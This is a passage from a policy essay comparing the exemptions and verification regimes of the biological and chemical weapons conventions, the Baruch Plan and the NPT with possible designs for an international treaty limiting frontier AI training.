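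The exception is in the definition of "for use as a weapon", which excludes work for "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". The convention's own list does not include bona fide research. In October 2001, Congress created a second offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system of a type or in a quantity that such a purpose does not reasonably justify. A jury could find a scientist's justification unreasonable, but the statute sets no numerical limit.

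American law is also more permissive than the convention in one respect, because the U.S. Code applies the protective exception to delivery systems as well as agents, while article I applies it only to agents. If the State Department's reading of article I is right, a project like Clear Vision could breach the treaty without anyone committing a crime under section 175. The same purpose test also protects a contractor such as Battelle, which would not need to rely on an exemption for the agency that hired it.

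This shows how national law can widen a treaty's exemption. If an AI treaty allowed some protective research, a national legislature could extend the permission to activities that the treaty banned.

### The inspection protocol and the working group

By 2001 governments had spent several years negotiating a protocol to add declarations and inspections to the convention. According to Miller and colleagues, the draft would have required countries to disclose where they did defensive research involving gene-splicing or the germs most likely to be used in weapons, and would have allowed inspectors to visit those sites. The sites would probably have included Battelle's laboratory in Ohio, which the Pentagon had chosen to make the modified anthrax.

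The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001 and the negotiations collapsed. Administration officials told the newspaper that the need to keep the defensive projects secret was a significant reason. Clarke denied this at the U.S. Department of Defense briefing, but also objected that the protocol would reveal information about American biodefence as well as confidential business information.

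The objection deserves some weight, because a list of the germs a country studies may tell an enemy which ones its vaccines cannot stop. Clarke also argued that the protocol could not do everything its supporters hoped, and she was probably right, because inspectors cannot see a scientist's intentions and a state can move illegal work to an undeclared site. But inspections would have made it harder to run secret defensive projects. The annual declarations that parties had already agreed to exchange did not do this. The United States left Clear Vision out of its declarations, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Clear Vision*.

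Governments returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Its mandate includes compliance, verification and "possible legally-binding measures", but it can adopt recommendations only by consensus. The chair's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) encouraged states to be more open voluntarily, but stated that voluntary openness does not replace verification.

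Delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, by the end of August 2026, according to Richard Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). The agreement is less secure than that figure suggests, because any state that rejects the whole text can withdraw its support for the parts it had accepted. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the references to legally binding verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also found deep disagreement over controls on exports of biological materials and technology.

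The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, urged delegates to agree on a report that week, and a path towards stronger verification was still under discussion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Any recommendations will go to a review conference in 2027. Each state still judges its own protective work, more than fifty years after the convention entered into force. Agreement on the report would not bring inspectors soon, because the draft's main proposal on verification is another working group to discuss what the arrangements might cover.

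### Defensive reasons for training a forbidden model

Suppose a ban on frontier AI training copied the protective wording of article I. An intelligence agency hears that a rival may be training a model that can break into military networks without human help. It tries to get a copy and fails, as the CIA failed to obtain a Soviet bomb. Its lawyers then advise that it may train a similar model, because it only wants to learn what the rival could build and whether its own networks would survive an attack. The agency may be sincere, but it ends up with the kind of system the ban was supposed to prevent.

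The CIA could limit the danger of its model bomb by leaving out the fuse and using harmless substitutes, but a trained AI model has no obvious equivalent of a missing fuse. Even if the agency isolated the computers, somebody might still steal the model, or a later government might use it for attacks. If the fear is loss of control, the danger begins during testing. The agency could train a smaller model instead, but it might lack the ability the agency wanted to study.

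The anthrax plan is a closer comparison, because a modified strain is dangerous in itself. But the vaccine protects the soldiers, so the laboratory needs only a small sample of the strain and can destroy it after testing the vaccine. In computer security, the model that finds weaknesses in an enemy's software can also find them in the agency's own, so the agency would have a good defensive reason to keep the model and run it as widely as possible.

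The defensive argument still has some merit. A government that does not know what a rival's AI can do may leave its hospitals and power stations exposed. It could learn a good deal by testing existing models and hiring people to attack its own systems, but perhaps not enough if the rival's model were much more capable than those.

Secret protective work can also provoke the threat it is meant to study. According to FAS, Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggest that an American deception campaign may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the United States had never given up biological weapons. A government that detected a rival's secret training run would have even more trouble telling whether it was defensive, and might start its own run for protection, which would give the rival a stronger system to prepare for.

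A protective exemption should be easier to limit in AI than in biology, because the computing used in a training run can be measured and a frontier run needs a very large number of chips. Drafters could therefore allow protective research only below a ceiling in FLOP and only in declared data centres, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention caps some protective work and requires states to declare where it happens. A big data centre is also harder to hide than a germ laboratory, though the Soviet Union concealed the purpose of dozens of institutes whose buildings were in plain view.

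Under a development monopoly, the international body could do the protective research itself. It could train a model under its own security rules, test its capabilities and share the results with every member, so that no national agency would need to build one. Agencies would probably resist, because their questions to the body would reveal weaknesses in their countries' defences to other members. American officials made much the same objection to the inspection protocol in 2001.

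## The Chemical Weapons Convention and capped protective work

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it permits defensive research, but it also limits how much of the most dangerous material a state may make and where. It has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Article I binds each member state directly, so armed forces have no exemption. Members may never develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. By the summer of 2023, members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared on joining.

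### Permitted purposes

Under article II of the convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps only types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Paragraph 9 permits peaceful activities such as industry, farming and medicine; work directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons; military uses that do not involve poisoning anyone, such as fuelling rockets; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

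India's national authority for the convention (NACWC) explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that the test of types and quantities guards against abuse of the test of intent. For example, a laboratory that claims to be testing gas masks would struggle to justify a warehouse full of nerve agent. But article II does not specify a permitted quantity for most chemicals.

### The one-tonne ceiling

Part VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets numerical limits on the chemicals in Schedule 1, which include nerve and blister agents. The annexes are as legally binding as the articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. The British government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* notes that Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no use in permitted activities, so strict limits have very little effect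 on industry.

A state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time for all permitted purposes combined. It may also acquire at most one tonne a year, whether it makes them, imports them or takes them from old weapons stocks. Without the annual limit, a state could run a large production line as long as it used the output quickly. Both limits apply to the whole country, so the army and the universities share them. A tonne could still kill a great many people, but it is tiny compared with the stockpiles armies once kept for war.

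Part VI also restricts where production can take place:

| Site | Permitted purposes | Limit on production | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | The national one-tonne ceiling | Yes |
| One additional protective site | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved sites | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
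| Small laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year each | No |

The exemption for small laboratories does not cover protective work. A university can make a few grams of a restricted chemical for medical research without telling the OPCW, but an army that wants a few grams to test a gas mask must get them from one of two declared sites. The convention therefore subjects defence research to closer oversight than medical research, whereas the AI laws now in force exempt defence and regulate civilians.

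The single small-scale facility also may not use reaction vessels that hold more than 100 litres or production lines set up to run continuously. These limits would slow down a government that expelled the inspectors and tried to build up a stockpile.

A state must give the OPCW the location and a detailed technical description of a new site at least 180 days before it opens. Every year it reports what each site produced and, before the next year begins, what it plans to produce and why. Inspectors visit the sites and monitor them with instruments. At the additional protective site, they must also verify that the quantities are consistent with the needs of the declared purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't assign anyone outside the government to make this check.

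Routine inspections cover only what a state declares. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but its government kept some weapons hidden. In a July statement (OPCW, 2025), the OPCW's director-general had "no doubt" that the former authorities had continuously tried, without success, to mislead the inspectors. The inspectors had long suspected that the declaration was incomplete, but they needed a cooperative government to find what was missing. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that they found a significant undeclared cache after President Bashar al-Assad fell and his successor promised to help.

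### Challenge inspections and managed access

To deal with undeclared sites, article IX of the convention lets any member ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including a military base. The suspected state cannot veto the inspection, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The suspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, but it can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site.

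Once inspectors are inside, the host can protect its secrets through managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains chemicals listed in the convention, and let the inspectors enter only a random selection of buildings. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. An air force could use these measures to prove that a hangar contains no nerve agent without revealing how its aircraft work.

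No challenge inspection had taken place by the end of November 2026, more than 29 years after the convention entered into force. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called the idea "uncharted territory". The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) was still about preparing for one.

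Sudan would be an obvious candidate. In April 2025 the United States announced that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with a paramilitary force. Sudan denied this and appointed a national committee to investigate. According to *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026), the committee's interim report, which members received in July 2026, found no evidence. The American ambassador to the OPCW, Nicole Shampaine, replied that domestic bodies could not replace independent verification, and called for "unhindered, transparent access" for the inspectors. Sudan's foreign ministry said it had offered to let American experts investigate on the ground and received no reply.

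The evidence grew in September 2026, when the Washington Post published material pointing to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions and the diversion of chlorine imported for civilian use. Former OPCW officials had also interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi. They found credible signs of exposure to toxic chemicals but could not conclude that chemical weapons were the cause, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). Chlorine is not in any of the convention's schedules because water treatment and industry use so much of it. The one-tonne ceiling so does not apply to it, and whether a cylinder is legal depends only on its purpose.

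The OPCW told The National (2026) that several states had formally asked Sudan for clarification, a milder step than an inspection. The United States (2026) had already asked Sudan, in a March statement to the Executive Council, to declare any munitions and production sites, and warned that Sudan's seat on the council might be in question. In November the members left Sudan off the list of African states for the council's next term, allAfrica reports.

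Governments have reasons not to request an inspection. They may have to reveal what their spies know, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim to have been cleared. That government may also demand an inspection in return. In Sudan, the inspectors would have to work in a war zone. Inspections depend on the members because the secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation", as the director-general of the OPCW (2025) reminded the council.

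The power may still deter some cheating, since no government can be sure that its rivals will never use it. But a state planning a secret programme would notice that nobody has used it yet. An AI treaty could avoid part of this problem by having inspectors visit a few randomly chosen undeclared data centres each year, so that no government had to accuse another.

### Exemptions in American law

Article VII requires each state to prohibit natural and legal persons from doing anything the convention forbids to the state itself, and to make violations a criminal offence. It does not require a state to make its own ministries criminally liable. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act binds the Crown, but another legislature could apply its law only to companies and individuals, leaving its government bound only by the treaty.

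The offence in the US criminal code's chapter on *Chemical Weapons* applies to "any person". The definition includes companies, public institutions, the fifty states and foreign governments, but does not expressly mention the federal government. A defence agency could therefore argue that the offence does not cover it, based on the usual presumption that "person" excludes the government.

The exemption for federal agencies is evidence against that argument, because agencies would not need an exemption from an offence that did not apply to them. The exemption is also narrow. Section 229(b) of *Chemical Weapons* covers holding or transferring a weapon until its destruction, but not developing, producing or using one. Congress needed a clause like this because the army had to possess its stockpile in order to destroy it. Now that the declared stockpile is gone, the exemption matters mainly for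 old shells that turn up and weapons that the authorities seize. A ban on frontier AI could similarly let an agency hold a forbidden model while arranging to delete it.

American law defines permitted military purposes more loosely than the convention does. The convention requires that these purposes have no connection with the use of chemical weapons and do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare. The American definition joins the two conditions with "or", so on a literal reading a military purpose has to meet only one of them. A court would probably try to interpret the statute consistently with the treaty, but a government lawyer could use the "or" to argue for a broader exemption.

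Congress made a much larger exception for inspections. Section 6727 of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title allows the president to refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. The convention gives no state this right. It protects military secrets through managed access, and the host is expected to let the inspectors in. A president who refused a challenge inspection would be acting legally under American law but breaching the treaty.

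No president is publicly known to have used this power. It still weakens the American position, because another government that wanted to keep inspectors out could cite section 6727 when the United States demanded access. The section requires any refusal to be consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but the president decides whether it is.

Other provisions give the government more control over inspections. The president can object to an individual inspector, and under the U.S. Code no court can review the objection. If a site's owner does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first show a judge probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. This protects private companies from arbitrary searches, but it is a high standard for an inspection meant to test a suspicion. As a condition of ratification, the Senate also barred sending samples taken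 in the United States to foreign laboratories for analysis.

### Law enforcement and the Moscow theatre siege

The law-enforcement purpose lets a state use some toxic chemicals on people, the least controversial being tear gas. The convention classes tear gas as a riot control agent, which it defines as an unscheduled chemical whose irritating or disabling effects soon wear off. Police may use these agents against a crowd, but article I forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare.

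The convention permits the use of chemicals for law enforcement "including" riot control, so it appears to allow other chemicals for other kinds of law enforcement. Congress relied on this breadth when it put capital punishment in the American definition of law enforcement. Schedule 1 chemicals cannot be used for law enforcement because Part VI does not list it among their permitted uses. For other chemicals, a government can argue about what counts as law enforcement and which substances are suitable for it.

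In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. After three days, Russian special forces pumped an aerosolised anaesthetic into the building and stormed it. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the effects of the chemical and the poor medical response. Russia presented the operation as a lawful rescue, and no state asked for a challenge inspection. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas, but found that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue badly and investigating it inadequately. The court ruled under human rights law and did not decide what the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed.

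The convention's members did not narrow the exemption until December 2021. They then decided, by 85 votes to 10, that using aerosolised chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia was among those that voted against. The decision interprets the convention without amending it, so a state that opposed it may dispute how far it is bound. The decision also does not cover other ways of delivering the same chemicals or expressly forbid research on them.

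A law-enforcement exemption would be wider in a ban on frontier AI training than in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because police forces and domestic intelligence agencies could find a use for almost any capable model. Drafters could avoid this by following Part VI and listing the few purposes for which an agency may train models. They could also let members settle disputed wording by majority vote, since under a unanimity rule a state that benefits from an exemption could block any attempt to narrow it.

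### A capped facility for AI

An AI treaty could copy much of Part VI. Each state would declare one data centre for protective research, describe it to the inspectorate months before it opened, and report its planned training runs every year. The treaty would cap the computing used in any single run and in the whole year. It could also limit the number of chips on the site, much as the convention limits the size of reaction vessels. A thousand chips like those in the El Capitan supercomputer, running all year at a third of their theoretical peak, would perform about 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of the total used to train Grok 4. To train a frontier model within a year, the state would have to bring in tens of thousands more chips, which inspectors would be very unlikely to miss.

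A training run can begin and end between two annual visits, so inspectors would have to stay at the site or leave monitoring devices on the chips. The OPCW kept inspectors at large destruction plants continuously while the plants were operating. But the states being inspected also fund the inspectors. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause its destruction work in Syria, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). A state could likewise weaken an AI inspectorate by withholding money, even if it allowed every inspection.

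Managed access would also need new rules. A chemical plant can log off its computers during an inspection because the inspectors are mainly interested in the tanks and pipes, but inspectors at a data centre would be there to examine the computers. The convention's rule on samples offers a better model, since it lets inspectors learn whether a forbidden chemical is present and little else. A monitoring device could similarly report whether a run had passed the ceiling without showing what data the agency was using.

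The compute ceiling would be less stable than the one-tonne limit. A tonne of nerve agent is as dangerous now as it was in 1993, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of compute, so members would have to lower the ceiling from time to time. They would also have to count the compute used to train any model the agency started from. Otherwise the agency could take a frontier model a company had trained before the ban, improve it with a short training run and stay under the ceiling.

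The comparison is weakest once the model exists. Inspectors can detect missing chemicals by weighing a site's stock and comparing it with records of what the site made, received, used and sent away. But an engineer can copy a model and leave the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors would find the declared model on the declared computers, and the site's records might not show that a second copy was running at an air base.

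Destroying a model is equally hard to verify. OPCW inspectors could confirm that a shell was destroyed by watching it go into a furnace, but if they watched an agency delete a file, they would not know whether other copies existed. In a challenge inspection, a host may take up to 108 hours to open a site, which would be more than enough time to move a model elsewhere over a network.

An AI treaty could therefore cap the models an agency trains, but not reliably the ones it keeps. Drafters would have to assume that any model from the protective facility might be copied and used for attacks, and set the cap on training low enough for other states to accept that risk.

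## Nuclear controls from the Baruch Plan to naval reactors

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each state do a small amount of dangerous work under inspection. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have given all dangerous nuclear work to an international authority and left none to national governments. A development monopoly for AI would be closer to this plan than to the convention. The proposal failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, agreed two decades later, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and allows the others to use nuclear material in warships without the usual inspections.

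### One owner for dangerous work

The idea came from a committee under Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official in the State Department, and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. The committee started work in January 1946 and in March delivered the US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its main author, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

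Oppenheimer and his colleagues rejected a system in which governments ran their own nuclear industries and inspectors checked that nobody made bombs. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations takes a country most of the way to a weapon, so inspectors would have had to judge what each government meant to do with the output. The panel proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority should control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. The encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan* describes the authority as the intended "sole owner" of the technology. Governments could still do work that the panel considered safe, such as operating small research reactors. If a government opened its own enrichment plant, that alone would prove a breach, whatever the government said the plant was for.

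A military exemption from an AI ban would give up this advantage. If no national agency may train a frontier model, inspectors only have to find a large training run. Allowing defence ministries to train such models for approved purposes would require inspectors to also establish the purpose of every run they find.

The panel also thought the authority should do research, because it doubted that good scientists would join a body that only policed other people's work. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no government could gain a long lead by seizing the plants on its own soil. If an international AI body kept all its data centres in one country, that country's government could gain such a lead by seizing them.

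### The order of steps

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech of 14 June. Baruch kept the international authority and gave it the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise illegal work. He also added punishments for violators that no Security Council member could veto.

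Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would keep its weapons until governments had agreed on a system of control, including punishments, and put it into effective operation. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign surveyors while American factories were still making bombs. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had openly acknowledged that Washington would benefit if the plan collapsed during the transition, because the plants would still be in the United States.

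Baruch's defence was that no country would give up "winning weapons" in return for words alone. The United States had only about nine bombs at the time, but they were the only ones in the world, and it could not take back its production secrets if another government cheated.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order five days later. His agreement would "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and require the destruction of existing ones, as the American ambassador in Moscow relayed it to Washington (Smith, 1946). Parties would destroy their stocks within three months of the agreement taking effect and pass laws to punish violators within six. The proposal had no international inspectors, so each government would have had to prosecute breaches, including its own. The United States would have lost its bombs with no way to find a secret Soviet project.

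Neither side conceded much. The United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 July, during the talks. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to accept periodic inspections of declared plants, but it never agreed to give up its veto or to let an international body own its nuclear industry.

At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based on Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote changed little because the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block them. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

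### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

While Baruch was asking other countries to accept international ownership, Congress was setting up national ownership. It passed the Atomic Energy Act in July 1946, and Truman signed it on 1 August, about seven weeks after Baruch's speech. The Act made a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that produced it, except small research facilities. Private companies could not make the material on their own account. The Commission could make bombs with the president's consent, an arrangement that survives in the current American criminal law on nuclear weapons. Companies and universities did much of the work under contract. For example, General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and the University of California ran Los Alamos.

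The Act could have accommodated Baruch's plan. Under Section 8, any provision of the Act that conflicted with a later international arrangement approved by the Senate or Congress would cease to have effect. If the Soviet Union had accepted Baruch's terms, the international monopoly could have replaced the American one without a long process of repeal. A country that banned private AI development before a treaty existed could copy this clause so that its agencies' exemption would end automatically when an international body took over. Legislators would still have to approve the treaty.

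The Act also prohibited sharing information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This shut out Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs. In January 1947, a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb, partly to avoid depending on the United States. They might have done so even without the Act's restrictions, but if one country held a monopoly on AI, its allies could likewise be pushed to start their own programmes.

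### Whether a fairer plan would have worked

Some historians put much of the blame on American policy. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon* (1980), presented Baruch's plan as a way to prolong the American monopoly. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), blamed the two governments more evenly, arguing that neither would take the risks the other required.

Others doubt that any American offer would have succeeded. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), has argued that Stalin would have wanted a Soviet bomb even if the Americans had been more open with him. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway introduces papers from Stalin's archive that mostly concern the last three months of the 1946 talks. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing an agreement was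 possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

The dates support this second view. Stalin had put the Soviet bomb project on an emergency footing in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and its first reactor started up on 25 December 1946, days before the vote. The American timetable cannot have caused a programme that was already running, but it did give the Soviet government a respectable reason to refuse. Nobody can know how Stalin would have answered a better offer. Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considered the plan a political failure but thought its comprehensive approach should inspire people working against the spread of nuclear weapons.

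Governments negotiating an AI monopoly would also have to settle who gives up capability first. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that the incentives to sign may depend heavily on the size of the gap. Baruch's timetable would let the United States keep training until inspectors had effective control of Chinese data centres, while China would have to reveal its sites when it was still behind. Gromyko's timetable would require everyone to delete their best models at the start. That would be an even worse deal for AI than it was for bombs, because inspectors cannot confirm that a government has deleted every copy.

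AI negotiators could arrange matching concessions, which were impossible in 1946 because only one country had bombs. The United States and China both train advanced models and could stop new training on the same day. They could then put monitoring equipment on equal shares of their chips in stages, with each stage depending on the last. A treaty could also define in advance what counts as a working system of control, such as monitors on 95% of known AI chips. This would prevent the leading country from repeatedly postponing its obligations by calling the controls inadequate.

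Existing models would remain a problem, since a government could hand over its best one and secretly keep a copy. The country that was ahead when training stopped would probably stay ahead for some time.

### Five states that kept their bombs

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, accepted that some countries already had the bomb. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The five may not help them do so, but the treaty does not limit the five countries' own arsenals.

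*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain in which the rest of the world gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for access to nuclear power. The treaty has worked better than its unfairness might suggest. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India never joined because it has always objected to a treaty that lets some members have nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. Israel and Pakistan never joined either. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

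The treaty is also unequal in requiring only the states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five nuclear-weapon states accept some voluntarily. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to inspection, mainly to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. The resulting agreement excludes facilities with "direct national security significance" to the United States, and the American government decides which those are. It can exempt its own facilities without breaching the treaty, which never required the United States to accept inspections.

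In return, article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and disarming, but sets no deadline. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts. But China is now expanding its arsenal, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces expired in February 2026. The 2026 conference to review the NPT ended in May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the Iran war and the five powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) says the immediate obstacle was apparently wording on Iran's nuclear programme that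 the United States insisted on, but also criticises the five powers for intransigence.

Other countries have few ways to enforce article VI. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, took the nuclear-armed states to the International Court of Justice in 2014. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, because the other states had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court declined to hear those three, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed the cases. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

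An AI treaty based on the NPT would recognise the countries that had trained frontier models before a certain date and let them continue. Those countries might sign it more readily than a total ban. A cut-off date already in the past would be safer than a future one, which would give other governments a reason to rush to train a model before it. The drafters should also set separate rules for keeping existing models and training new ones. The NPT lets the five recognised nuclear states build more and better bombs indefinitely, but an AI treaty could let the early leaders keep using their existing models for a fixed period while barring them from training more.

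Scher points out that governments own nuclear weapons while companies develop AI, so negotiators would first have to decide whether an exception for the leading countries covered OpenAI and Google or only those countries' governments. He also argues that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose aims conflict with those of its makers) would destroy the country that built it along with everyone else. A government that accepted this argument would have less reason to insist on an exemption than it had with the bomb, though one that trusted its own engineers would not accept it.

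### Paragraph 14, step by step

The NPT's second exception is for states without nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to accept safeguards on nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities", and the treaty's prohibitions cover only weapons and other explosive devices. A submarine reactor falls outside both provisions because it has a military use but is not an explosive device. *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Mayhew, 2023) explains that the treaty therefore does not forbid such a reactor, however highly enriched its fuel.

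The procedure for taking material out of safeguards is in paragraph 14 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for its agreements with these countries, also known as INFCIRC/153. In each country's own agreement it usually appears as article 14. It works as follows:

1. The state tells the agency about the activity. It must make clear that the use will not break any promise to keep this particular material for peaceful purposes, such as a promise to the supplier.
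2. The state also makes clear that it will not use the material for nuclear weapons or other explosive devices while safeguards are off.
3. The state and the agency make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
4. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports.
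5. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The agency must agree to the arrangement, but it has little room to refuse. Under the model text, it must give its agreement "as promptly as possible", and that agreement may deal only with matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. The agency may not ask for classified knowledge of the military activity, and its agreement does not amount to approval of that activity. Mayhew traces these limits to the committee that negotiated the text. The agency's director general had proposed that the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the IAEA, approve each arrangement. Committee members objected that no country should be able to block a use the treaty allowed.

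Paragraph 14 does not specify when a military activity begins. It could begin when the fuel goes into a reactor, or much earlier, when a factory makes the fuel or enriches the uranium. The earlier it begins, the less of the process inspectors can check. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb, and an American or British submarine carries hundreds of kilograms of fuel, according to independent estimates. Managed access, which chemical weapons inspectors use to protect military secrets, would be of limited help with a reactor that spends months under the sea.

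### Australia, Brazil and South Korea

No state had made a paragraph 14 arrangement by 2023, when Mayhew wrote, although the text was half a century old. Canada planned a fleet of nuclear submarines in 1987 but cancelled it two years later. Australia may be the first to make an arrangement. Under AUKUS, a 2021 pact with Britain and the United States, it is to replace its six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones.

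Australia was still negotiating with the IAEA in June 2026 over the new facilities and the zones within which inspectors would account for nuclear material, according to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, in *Any other business (AUKUS partners' update)* (2026). The three partners promised that the IAEA could confirm that Australia had diverted no declared material at any stage of the submarines' lives. Their case may be stronger than those of some later applicants, because Australia will receive sealed reactors that never need refuelling and has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the programme.

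Brazil is in a different position because it makes its own fuel. In December 2021 it asked the agency for talks on "special procedures", its safeguards agreement's equivalent of paragraph 14, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024). The talks had sped up by November 2025, according to Japan (Shimizu, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, 2025). In a 2026 statement, Brazil argued that there should be "no one-size-fits-all approach" to naval reactors and insisted that additional protocols, which give inspectors wider access, are voluntary. Brazil has not signed one, so the agency has fewer ways of checking for undeclared work there than in Australia.

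South Korea has joined them by giving formal notice that it wanted to begin article 14 talks, as The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reported in September. The United States had approved the plan the previous November, but the two countries have not settled who will supply the fuel. InDepthNews had warned that the Australian and Brazilian programmes could encourage South Korea and Japan to follow, and that some governments saw a "loophole" emerging.

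China is the main opponent. At the November 2026 board meeting, its ambassador, Li Song, said that the board and all member states should decide how the agency monitors South Korea's submarine fuel, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026). The United States replied that the agency already has authority to negotiate such arrangements. Britain had made the same case for AUKUS in September. It added in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) that any finished arrangement would go to the board for "appropriate action", and it called China's complaints politically motivated.

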